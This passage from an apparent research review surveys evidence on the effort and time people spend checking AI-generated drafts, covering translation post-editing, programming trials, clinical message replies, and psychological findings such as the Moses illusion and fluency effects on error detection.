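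*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), the survey of 319 knowledge workers mentioned earlier, covers a wider range of jobs. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues asked the workers to compare the effort of a task with and without AI, for each of six kinds of thinking. The workers reported less effort with AI in most examples, but the share was 79% for comprehension and 55% for evaluation, the lowest of the six. They described spending less effort on gathering information and more on verifying it, and less on carrying out a task than on overseeing it. We would expect this if AI does much of the producing and people do the checking. We can't tell from their answers whether they verified enough, and the answers depend on their memory of how hard a task used to be.

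### Is AI text itself easier to read?

One possible reason for lower effort is that AI text is easier to read. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, using predicted reading times instead of human readers. They trained a program on eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word. They then had a language model rewrite 496 news articles with the same facts, and compared the predictions for each original and its rewrite.

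The program predicted that the average rewrite would take 115.6 seconds to read, compared with 117.1 for the original. The rewrites were shorter, but each word would take slightly longer to read, 233.4 milliseconds instead of 229.9. The language model had used longer and rarer words, although readers would be more likely to expect them in context.

We can't conclude much about real readers from differences this small. The program's predictions for a text are off by about 15 milliseconds per word on average, over four times the difference between rewrites and originals. Random errors would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but adding pairs wouldn't remove a consistent error in the predictions for AI text. There could be such an error because Cekini and colleagues trained the program on newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedia texts, all written by humans.

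Danish researchers measured readers' eye movements and pupils and reached a different result, Brown (2025) reports in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing*. They asked Microsoft's Copilot to imitate Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, and used a camera to track the eyes of twelve adults as each read six short texts, some by the three writers and some by Copilot. The readers' eyes rested on the AI text for shorter periods, which suggests easier reading or skimming. But their pupils were wider for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen, which would suggest more effort or more interest.

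The two results are compatible because the texts differed. Copilot's imitations had shorter sentences and fewer long words than the originals, while the news rewrites had longer words than their originals. How easy AI text is to read therefore depends on the model, the instructions and what it is compared with. Both results come from ordinary reading, not from checking a text against its sources.

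### Brain activity and memory

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an EEG study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is the most widely reported evidence that people think less when they use AI. The researchers had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity at one place was related to activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

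Critics have objected to the small groups, of 18 people each, and to the EEG analysis. The ChatGPT group's weaker connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean that its members made less effort. They spent part of their time typing requests and reading replies, and connectivity can vary with the task. It can also be weaker when people work skillfully and efficiently. Even if the ChatGPT group did think less, the experiment was about how people choose to write when they have a chatbot. The researchers did not ask anyone to find errors in a finished text, so the recordings don't measure how much effort careful checking takes.

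Kosmyna and colleagues also found that most of the ChatGPT users could not correctly quote from an essay they had just finished, while most of the others could. This agrees with *The Generation Effect* (1978), in which Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf found that people remembered a word better if they had produced it than if they had read it. Some people in the study read pairs of words such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to come up with the second word. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007) pooled the 86 studies that Feigh draws on and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations for producing the words. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who produced the words would remember more words than about 66% of those who only read them.

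People remember words they produce better than words they only read, even when producing them takes hardly any work, as in completing "f" to "fast". So the effect doesn't show that producing takes more effort. But poorer memory can make checking harder. A writer who puts 4 per cent on page 2 may notice the mismatch when typing 14 per cent on page 30. A reviewer is more likely to have forgotten the first figure and have to look back for it, which takes extra effort. Editors who rewrite passages produce some of the words themselves and may get part of the memory benefit.

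### Effort spent and effort needed

Apart from the second-task experiments, most of this evidence concerns how hard people actually worked when nobody required them to find every error. In *Cognitive load and cognitive effort*, the translation researchers Gieshoff and Hunziker Heeb (2023) distinguish models of load, which comes from the demands of the task, from models of effort, which depends on how a person allocates attention. People can put little effort into a task even when its load is high.

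Research on vigilance suggests that checking text thoroughly may take a lot of mental effort. Vigilance tasks require people to watch for rare signals, such as a faint mark on a radar screen. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that these tasks are demanding, although psychologists had long regarded them as dull and too undemanding. In the experiments they reviewed, people rated such tasks as demanding on the NASA-TLX and felt more stressed afterwards, even though they had little to do except watch. Their performance also tended to fall over time.

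Someone looking for a few errors in a long, mostly correct text has to stay ready for something that rarely appears, like someone watching a screen for a signal. Checking a text is easier in that a reader can slow down, go back or take a break, whereas a signal on a screen disappears if the watcher misses it. But watchers know what the signal looks like, while a reader may be looking for an invented source, a wrong figure and a missing caveat at the same time, which makes checking harder.

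Checkers also have to judge how far to trust their own judgement. Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2024) discuss this as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*. When the manager sees a claim that reading scores rose by 14 per cent and finds it believable, they need to ask whether they know enough about tutoring for that feeling to count as evidence. If they don't, they have to decide whether to look the figure up. Writers face fewer such questions, since they can keep to what they know. The paper bases its argument on earlier psychology and does not measure how much effort this monitoring takes.

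People can put in much less effort than a thorough check requires. One of the ten translators in the English–Hindi experiment accepted 68% of the machine translations without editing them, nearly three times the next highest share, and the researchers excluded that translator's data. A doctor in the cataract experiment noticed that a draft told patients to wait one week before washing their hair. The doctor would have said two weeks, but left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

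The doctors' low effort may have been enough for most of the drafts, which were good. When Sharma and colleagues had other doctors rate the answers without knowing how they had been produced, the answers based on AI drafts scored higher for accuracy and completeness than those written from scratch. But the researchers had not planted any errors, so they could not calculate a catch rate, and low effort on good drafts doesn't show how much effort a doctor would need to find the serious error in a bad one.

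## How much time does checking take?

Researchers have timed translators, programmers and doctors working with and without a machine's draft. The translators saved time, the programmers in the best-known trial lost time, and the doctors took about as long either way. These studies can't show how long a check must take to catch most errors, but they give some idea of when checking and repairing a draft is quicker than starting from scratch.

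### Translation

Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022), in *DivEMT*, gave 112 short English documents to 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages. For each document, one translator worked from scratch, another corrected a Google Translate version, and the third corrected a version by mBART-50, a freely available and generally weaker system. The translators rotated among the three jobs so that one fast translator would not distort the comparison. The table shows median speeds.

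| Target language | Words per minute from scratch | Speed-up with Google Translate | Speed-up with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 32% | 23% |

Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in every language. The Dutch translators took less than half as long with Google Translate, while the Arabic translators saved only about 9% of their time with mBART-50. The Ukrainian translators left only about 3% of Google's sentences unchanged but still worked 71% faster. Sarti and colleagues asked for translations good enough to publish but did not assess the results, so the translators may have saved some of the time by leaving errors in.

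Four of the 18 translators felt that post-editing was slower, although all 18 were faster at it. Sarti and colleagues suggest that the worst machine translations shaped people's impressions more than the average ones did.

These speed-ups are out of date, since the Google Translate output dates from around October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some newer machine translations need little correction. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators who edited abstracts made about eight edits per 100 words. Experts in language technology made at least ten more per 100 words, perhaps because they were less used to post-editing guidelines. But a text that needs few edits may still take a long time to check, like the tutoring summary with the wrong figure.

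Editing times also vary greatly from person to person. *QE4PE* (2025) timed translators as they edited machine translations with and without highlights on possible errors. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times when it included who was editing and which passage they were working on, and 41% when it didn't. Highlights alone did not predict editing time, although on biomedical texts two-thirds of the translators who had used them were slower with them, and some took twice as long. These results don't compare editing with translating from scratch, so they don't show how much time a translator saves with a current language model.

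### Programming

Programmers who use AI also have to read its output, decide whether to accept it, and repair it, though code differs from prose. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial of programming with AI, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, typically lasting about two hours, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use.

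Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The four translators misjudged in the opposite direction, so in neither case could people tell from how the work felt whether they were saving time.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the data and got 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. Without correcting for the slightly harder tasks the AI group happened to get, the figure was 34%. The developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long any particular task would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

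Becker and colleagues also labeled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. In a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, those shares come to about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Reviewing contributed to the slowdown but can't fully explain it, because developers also had to write prompts and spent more time idle, while they saved time on coding and looking things up. Some checking of AI code was probably labeled as testing and debugging, which was a separate category.

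The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. When they rejected one, they had spent time reading it and still had to write the code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and solving it without AI. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. They were working on established projects with strict standards, where an almost correct draft is not enough.

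METR has since tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues describe an experiment that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time METR estimated that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both results are compatible with no effect, and the plausible range for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

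METR regards these figures as unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they didn't submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

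We can't fill the gap by asking developers. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. METR doubts that the speedups are as large as people report, partly because developers in its first trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. Its own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

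Better models seem to save their users time on at least some tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people tried to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. But nobody worked without AI, and the task was unusually easy to check, since running the program shows how fast it is.

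### Replies to patients

Answering patients' messages is closer to ordinary writing, and hospital software records when doctors open a message, start a reply and send it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Fifty-two had volunteered to receive AI drafts and were randomly assigned to get them immediately or three weeks later. The other 70 received none. Physicians who got drafts could start from them or ignore them.

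When doctors had drafts available, the time between opening a message and starting a reply rose by 21.8%. The time spent on the reply itself fell by 5.9%, which could be chance. One group had typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying before drafts were available, so the changes amount to about six seconds more reading and four seconds less writing. Replies also became 17.9% longer. Sending a fuller answer in the same time may be a benefit, although the patient then has more to read.

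In a Dutch hospital the time saved on writing also went into reading. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 2024. The table shows median times in seconds. (Medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole.)

| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing or editing | Total |
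|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started with the draft and kept at least a tenth of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started with the draft and kept less than a tenth | 54 | 100 | 171 |

The four-second difference between the first two totals could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who replaced nearly all of a draft spent time reading it, then took at least as long to write as those who started with a blank page. The comparison may make the drafts look better than they are, because clinicians chose when to use one and may have used them for easier questions.

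The eye surgeons in the cataract experiment, by contrast, saved time, but they were answering common questions about a single operation and left most drafts unchanged. In the Dutch hospital, 14 specialties used the same general instructions for the model, and only a quarter of all replies kept at least a tenth of the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found inconsistent savings in measured time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The studies date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may well produce drafts that doctors can keep more often.

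### Checking a summary of one's own story

Checking can be very quick if the checker already knows what the text should contain. Reporters at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, write their own stories, and AI then produces a short version of each, which the reporter and an editor both check. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes this as a counterexample to Karen Feigh's argument that catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden.

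Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to check the AI's short version, and that the editor takes another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. If an editor would look over a handwritten version anyway, only the reporter's time matters, and using AI clearly saves time. If not, the two checks together take up to about four minutes, so using AI may save no time on some stories.

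Vold's figures are estimates. He also guesses that one summary in ten needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter thinks is the main point. Trattner discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research center he directs. The figures are still plausible because the reporter has just written the story and can compare the summary with it from memory.

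METR's developers lost time using AI even though they knew their projects well, and there was some evidence that it slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. An expert can check a draft faster than a novice, but can also do the job faster without a draft. The reporters seem to save time because they can use about nine in ten drafts after only a quick look, while the developers rejected more than half of theirs.

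At VG, a national newspaper that Schibsted also owns, one model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six first attempts. The journalist then checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The second model saves people from reading the rejected attempts, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how often it was right or how many bad suggestions it let through.

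### Time that moves to the reader

Office workers report much longer checks. Trattner cites a survey by researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. The 1,150 US employees surveyed said each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. In another survey he cites, by the software company Workday, 3,200 employees who use AI said rework took up nearly 40% of the time it saved them.

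These reports don't contradict the Norwegian estimates. A colleague who receives workslop didn't do the work and may not have the sources, so they have to work out what the right answer is before they can correct anything. The documents are also likely to be longer. The two-hour figure covers only work that turned out to be bad, while Vold's estimate covers all summaries, most of which are fine. If one document in ten took two hours to sort out and the other nine took a minute each, the average would be about 13 minutes. However, like METR's respondents, these employees estimated their own time, and they may remember the worst cases best.

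The manager with the tutoring summary could save half an hour by sending it out unchecked, but if six school board members each spend ten minutes wondering why its 14 per cent doesn't match the report, they lose an hour between them. Lijo makes the same point with two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more, but whoever finds the wrong figures will have to spend time on them.

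To decide whether such a saving is real, Lijo calculates how much an error may cost before the saving disappears:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall as long as each extra error wastes less than 600 minutes. The second analyst saved 28 minutes by skipping the check but let through two errors. If every draft were like that one, skipping the check would save time overall only if each error wasted less than 14 minutes.

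Lijo also works out how long someone should check if they care about everyone's time, including that of later readers. The model assumes that a draft has at most one serious error and that the chance of finding it rises with time, but more and more slowly. The best checking time is then

best checking time = k × ln(error rate ÷ threshold)

Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, and the threshold is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed one takes ten hours. The threshold is then about 0.85%. The best length for a check is about 16 minutes if 20% of drafts have an error, and about four minutes if 2% do. Someone who thinks the rate is 2% when it is really 20% may look faster because they finish each draft about 12 minutes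 sooner, but the team's total time per draft is about 33 minutes longer once others have dealt with the missed errors. These numbers come from a theory, not from timing people.

Claims about AI's speed often leave out the time spent checking. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. When the GDPval paper included the time experts need to review the output and redo whatever fails, the speedup for GPT-5 fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo calculates from the same data that review alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were right. Reviewing therefore took about 28% as long as doing the task by hand.

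*AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to a debt that someone else often has to repay, such as a judge, a teacher or a client. The comparison fits the analysts well, but it only addresses who has to do the extra work and doesn't measure how much there is. Figures from software companies are consistent with it. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. The researchers attribute the difference to the steps that people still do after the code is written. Review is only one of those steps, so we can't tell how much of the delay comes from checking.

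A randomized trial in software development showed the shift more directly. Before programmers add new code to a shared project, a colleague usually reviews it and comments on what should change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) tested an AI tool that drafted changes from those comments to help the code's author. But reviewers could also see the drafts and felt responsible for checking them, and they spent 5.5% longer reviewing the code. In a second trial, the tool still showed its drafts to authors but hid them from reviewers unless they chose to look, and the increase in review time disappeared.

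## Why do readers miss errors in fluent text?

Readers can give a text plenty of time and still miss its errors, because they ordinarily read to understand what the writer means, not to find errors. To do this, they combine the words on the page with what they already know. When the two differ slightly, readers often settle on whatever makes sense without realizing it.

Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, argue that people understand a sentence only as precisely as their task requires. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people answer yes when asked whether Mary bathed the baby, although the grammar rules that out. When students heard "the dog was bitten by the man", a large proportion misidentified who did the biting. English speakers expect the first noun to be the one that acts, and dogs bite men more often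 than the reverse.

Readers tend to understand a sentence as its writer probably meant it, even if it states something else. This usually helps, because people make slips such as "I left the briefcase in my cigar", and a listener who took every slip literally would often be confused. But someone checking a text needs to know what each sentence actually states, so this habit makes them more likely to miss errors.

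### The Moses illusion

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even if they know that the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson reported this in 1981, after warning participants that something might be wrong with some of the questions. Participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if they were sound, despite knowing the relevant facts, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. When Erickson and Mattson instead asked whether statements were true, people missed 26.5% of the errors. Nobody missed the error when Moses was replaced with Nixon.

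The usual explanation is that readers compare a sentence with memory and accept it if enough of it matches. On this account, readers can miss the error when a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah, because both are bearded Old Testament figures with a story about water. They notice the error if the question names Nixon, because he has too little in common with Noah.

Another possibility is that people notice the error but answer the question they think the experimenter meant. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an answer to every question and explained when to use it. In their first experiment, 98 students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions. Some of these students may not have known the facts, since others from the same pool could answer only about 70% of the underlying questions. In later experiments, participants could win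 or lose money on their answers. This reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of motivation explains little of it.

People are much less likely to notice an error when it fits the context. Büttner (2002) tabulates two decades of these experiments in *Moses and the Ark*, including several in which Barton and Sanford asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of an accident. In one version, 80% of people noticed the error when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26% when it was a plane crash. Readers expect deaths in a plane crash, so a question about burial seems natural.

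Readers are also more likely to miss an error when the sentence puts the focus on something else. In a French experiment that Büttner lists, people missed 9.2% of wrong names when the name was in focus ("It was Moses who...") and 34.1% when it wasn't. In another experiment, people whose only job was to spot faulty questions caught 62% of them, compared with 40% for people who also had to answer the questions. But Büttner suspects this was mainly because the first group was more willing to call a question faulty, which would also produce more false alarms.

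Knowing a subject well makes readers somewhat less likely to miss errors. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, found that experts were less prone to the illusion when the errors were in their own fields. The invented 2019 paper in the tutoring summary resembles Moses more than Nixon, because economists do publish papers on tutoring. A language model writes what is likely in context, so many of its errors will probably fit their context too.

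### The illusion of knowing

To catch the Moses error, readers have to remember a fact that isn't in the text. A contradiction within a text ought to be easier to find, because both statements are on the page. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 students three short texts each, two of which ended in a pair of contradictory sentences. The researchers asked the students to look for contradictions and showed them examples first. In one text, polls found frequent swings in party support, but the next sentence explained "this stability" in people's opinions.

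The students also rated their understanding of each text on a four-point scale. Glenberg and colleagues counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a student missed the contradiction but chose one of the top two ratings.

| Length of text | How the second sentence presented the contradictory information | Students who found the contradiction | Students with an illusion of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
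| One paragraph | As something already mentioned | 42 of 47 (89%) | 6% |
| One paragraph | As something new | 32 of 47 (68%) | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As something already mentioned | 30 of 47 (64%) | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As something new | 18 of 47 (38%) | 51% |

The wording made a difference because readers who see "this stability" look back for the stability and find the swings instead. In the other version, the sentence ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which looks like a new conclusion, so readers add it to what they have understood so far without comparing it with anything. In a longer text, they also have more earlier material to connect it to, most of which doesn't conflict with it.

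In the hardest version, 24 of the 29 students who missed the contradiction believed they had understood the text. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term. If so, clear, grammatical prose gives readers few reasons to stop, whether or not its facts are correct. The students also marked contradictions in some texts that had none, so a general reluctance to report problems does not explain their misses.

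### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

Readers may believe what they read partly because ease of reading feels like a sign of truth. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence for this in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009). For example, people are a little more likely to judge a statement true if the color of its text stands out clearly from the background.

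Song and Schwarz applied the idea to the Moses illusion in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*. People who read the questions in a hard-to-read font noticed more of the faulty ones but gave fewer correct answers to the sound ones. The font seems to have made them distrust their first answer in general, but no better at telling which questions were faulty. These experiments varied the print, not the wording, so they are only indirect evidence that well-written AI text seems truer than it is.

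Daniel Gilbert and colleagues made the stronger claim that people accept every statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. They took this idea from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, whereas René Descartes had held that people can understand a statement first and then decide whether to believe it. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares Spinoza's view to a library that labels only its fiction, so the librarian will take a new novel for nonfiction until somebody has read and labeled it. If minds work this way, interrupting people should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not true ones for false.

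To test this, Gilbert and colleagues showed 35 students made-up vocabulary such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in most cases followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button when they heard it. In a later test, students correctly identified 55% of true statements without this interruption and 58% with it. For false statements, the share fell from 55% to 35%. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so these figures are imprecise.

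Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone got a similar result with more realistic material in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports in which the color of the text showed which statements were false. Those who did a second task while reading were more likely to remember the false statements as true, and these statements influenced the prison terms they recommended.

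However, these readers couldn't know anything about twyrins or an imaginary defendant, so they had only the labels to go on. *You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) used statements that readers could check against their own knowledge. Readers rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. Reading a false statement also interfered with answering "yes" in a task unrelated to meaning, which suggests that they had rejected the statement automatically.

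In a conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the vocabulary experiment with statements about the real world. People took more false statements for true than true ones for false when the statements were plausible, but the pattern reversed when they were implausible. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's view that people accept everything at first. Some philosophers still defend his view, and *Belief* argues that people often believe a claim without checking its plausibility or source.

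Dan Sperber and colleagues replied to Gilbert in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argued that believing everything we understand would be too risky, because other people sometimes mislead us. They thought people monitor both the source of a claim and its content, and that Gilbert's participants had no reason to do so because the made-up facts did not matter to them. An experiment by Schul and colleagues, which Richter and colleagues describe, supports the part about sources. Participants classified words, each shown after another word. When they had just seen a face they had learned to associate with false messages, a preceding word with the opposite meaning ("hollow" before "full") helped them more than one with a similar meaning. This suggests that distrust brings contrary ideas to mind.

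On balance, the evidence favors Gilbert's critics when readers know the subject. But a manager who knows nothing about typical reading scores has little to check the 14 per cent against, just as Gilbert's students had little to check claims about twyrins against. Distrusting the source is of limited help, because the manager still doesn't know which sentence is wrong. Even readers with relevant knowledge mainly catch claims that clearly contradict it. The Moses illusion shows that they can know the truth and still accept a false claim that is close to it.

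### One's own text and a stranger's

Some evidence suggests that people check other people's writing better than their own. In 1993, Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton had students proofread essays and found that errors were harder to detect in an essay the student had written. Writers remember what they meant to write and tend to see it on the page even when it isn't there, whereas someone reading a language model's draft has no such memory.

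People are also more critical of arguments they think are someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems, justify their answers, and then evaluate arguments presented as other participants'. One of these arguments was their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

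People don't necessarily check AI text well just because somebody else wrote it. Trouche and colleagues had also misled these participants about their own answer, so that the argument seemed to support a different answer from theirs. People look for flaws in an argument when they disagree with its conclusion. A manager who asks for a summary of an unread report has no conclusion to defend, and a person who asks a model to argue for their own opinion will probably agree with the result.

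The advantage of proofreading text someone else wrote may not help much with AI text. A new reader is better at noticing slips that are visible on the page, such as typos, but language models make few of these. The person who wrote a report would be more likely to catch a wrong figure in it, because they know the right one.

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) also gives no sign that people treat machine drafts more harshly than their own. On a scale where 0 means no changes, students' edits to a machine translation scored 0.210, while the revisions students made to their own first drafts in an earlier study scored 0.229. The difference is small, and the machine's draft may have needed less work.

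### Errors in more fluent translations

Yamada mainly studied what happens when machine translation improves. In 2014, a group of 43 Japanese students corrected a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs that an older version of Google Translate had translated. Yamada repeated the experiment with 28 similar students after Google switched to neural networks, which produce more natural sentences.

| | Older system | Neural system |
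|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors students corrected, on average | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Perceived effort, with translating from scratch as 100 | 75 | 79 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the better draft, with no statistically significant difference in perceived effort. Yamada suggests that neural systems make errors more like those of human translators, which are harder for students to correct. Even so, the final translations had fewer than half as many major errors as before. Editors who catch a smaller share of errors can still produce a better text if the draft starts with far fewer.

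The result doesn't show that fluent prose makes readers less alert. The neural system may have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones, so equally attentive students would still catch a smaller share. Tierney described the same effect for misprints after several readings. Or the students may have checked less closely because most of the draft was right. The passage had only ten major errors, so two unusually hard ones could also account for the whole difference. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to plant the same errors in a fluent draft and a clumsy one.

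Errors of meaning seem to survive editing more often than errors of style. Yamada cites Comparin and Mendes's study of English–Italian translations, in which editors corrected 85% of the errors but left a relatively high number of accuracy errors. Professional translators also miss many errors in recent drafts. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, translators left 131 of 358 faulty passages (37%) unchanged, while experts in language technology left 68 of 353 (19%). The experts made 33 correct passages worse and the translators 26, but that difference was not statistically significant.

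### How a draft shapes the edited text

Even an editor who corrects every error may keep wording that they would never have chosen. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for traces of this by comparing translations from scratch with post-edited and raw machine translations in six sets of texts. One measure was lexical variety:

lexical variety = number of different words ÷ total number of words

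Editors moved the machine translations only partway towards what a human would write. Variety was 3% to 11% lower in the raw machine translations than in translations written from scratch, and 1% to 5% lower in the post-edited ones. In the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, post-edited texts were usually closer to the source language than human translations were, but further from it than the raw machine output.

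This is a difference in style, and Toral notes that earlier studies found post-edited translations had as few errors as human ones, or fewer. Some of the comparisons are uneven, since volunteers probably produced some of the from-scratch translations. But the pattern also appears outside translation and with newer systems. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people who edited AI-written abstracts improved them mainly by replacing and cutting words, and the results still differed measurably from abstracts by human authors.

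Anchoring happens when a starting point pulls people's later judgements towards it. A draft can anchor content as well as style, as Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* They asked 30 beginners to describe short videos for blind viewers, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing one of two kinds of AI draft. The better drafts came from a model given professional guidelines and information about the video. By the researchers' measure, editors kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the worse ones.

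The editors could check every sentence against the video. Yet when a draft about paper folding described a 45-degree turn and the video showed 90 degrees, only one of 13 editors corrected it. Some corrected an obviously wrong fold in the description of the same video. Another editor added a missing action to a description of the film *Tangled* but kept the draft's "the woman" instead of naming Rapunzel.

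Omissions give the clearest comparison, because Do and colleagues could also see what people included without a draft. One cooking video showed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both AI drafts left out. Of the 16 people who wrote descriptions from scratch, and so had to decide for themselves what to describe, 14 included it. Only six of the 14 who edited a draft added it, five of the eight with the better draft and one of the six with the worse. The groups are tiny, and those with the worse draft had many other faults to fix. One participant preferred to work without a draft to avoid "bias for observation", and Do and colleagues suggest letting people watch the video before they see a draft.

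Specialists with plenty to add may be less constrained by an AI draft. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate experts turned an AI draft into a longer report. They kept most of the draft's sentences in some form, but most of the final report's sentences were new.

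## Why do people check less when a system is usually right?

A manager who has had twenty good summaries from a language model will probably check the next one less closely than the first. People do the same with autopilots and engine alarms, so fluent wording explains little of it. Researchers have studied the habit since the Second World War, mostly in people who watched instruments, flew simulators or searched images.

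### From radar screens to automated cockpits

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrol missed more signals as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test around a blank clock face and published the results in 1948. The clock's pointer jumped one step every second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

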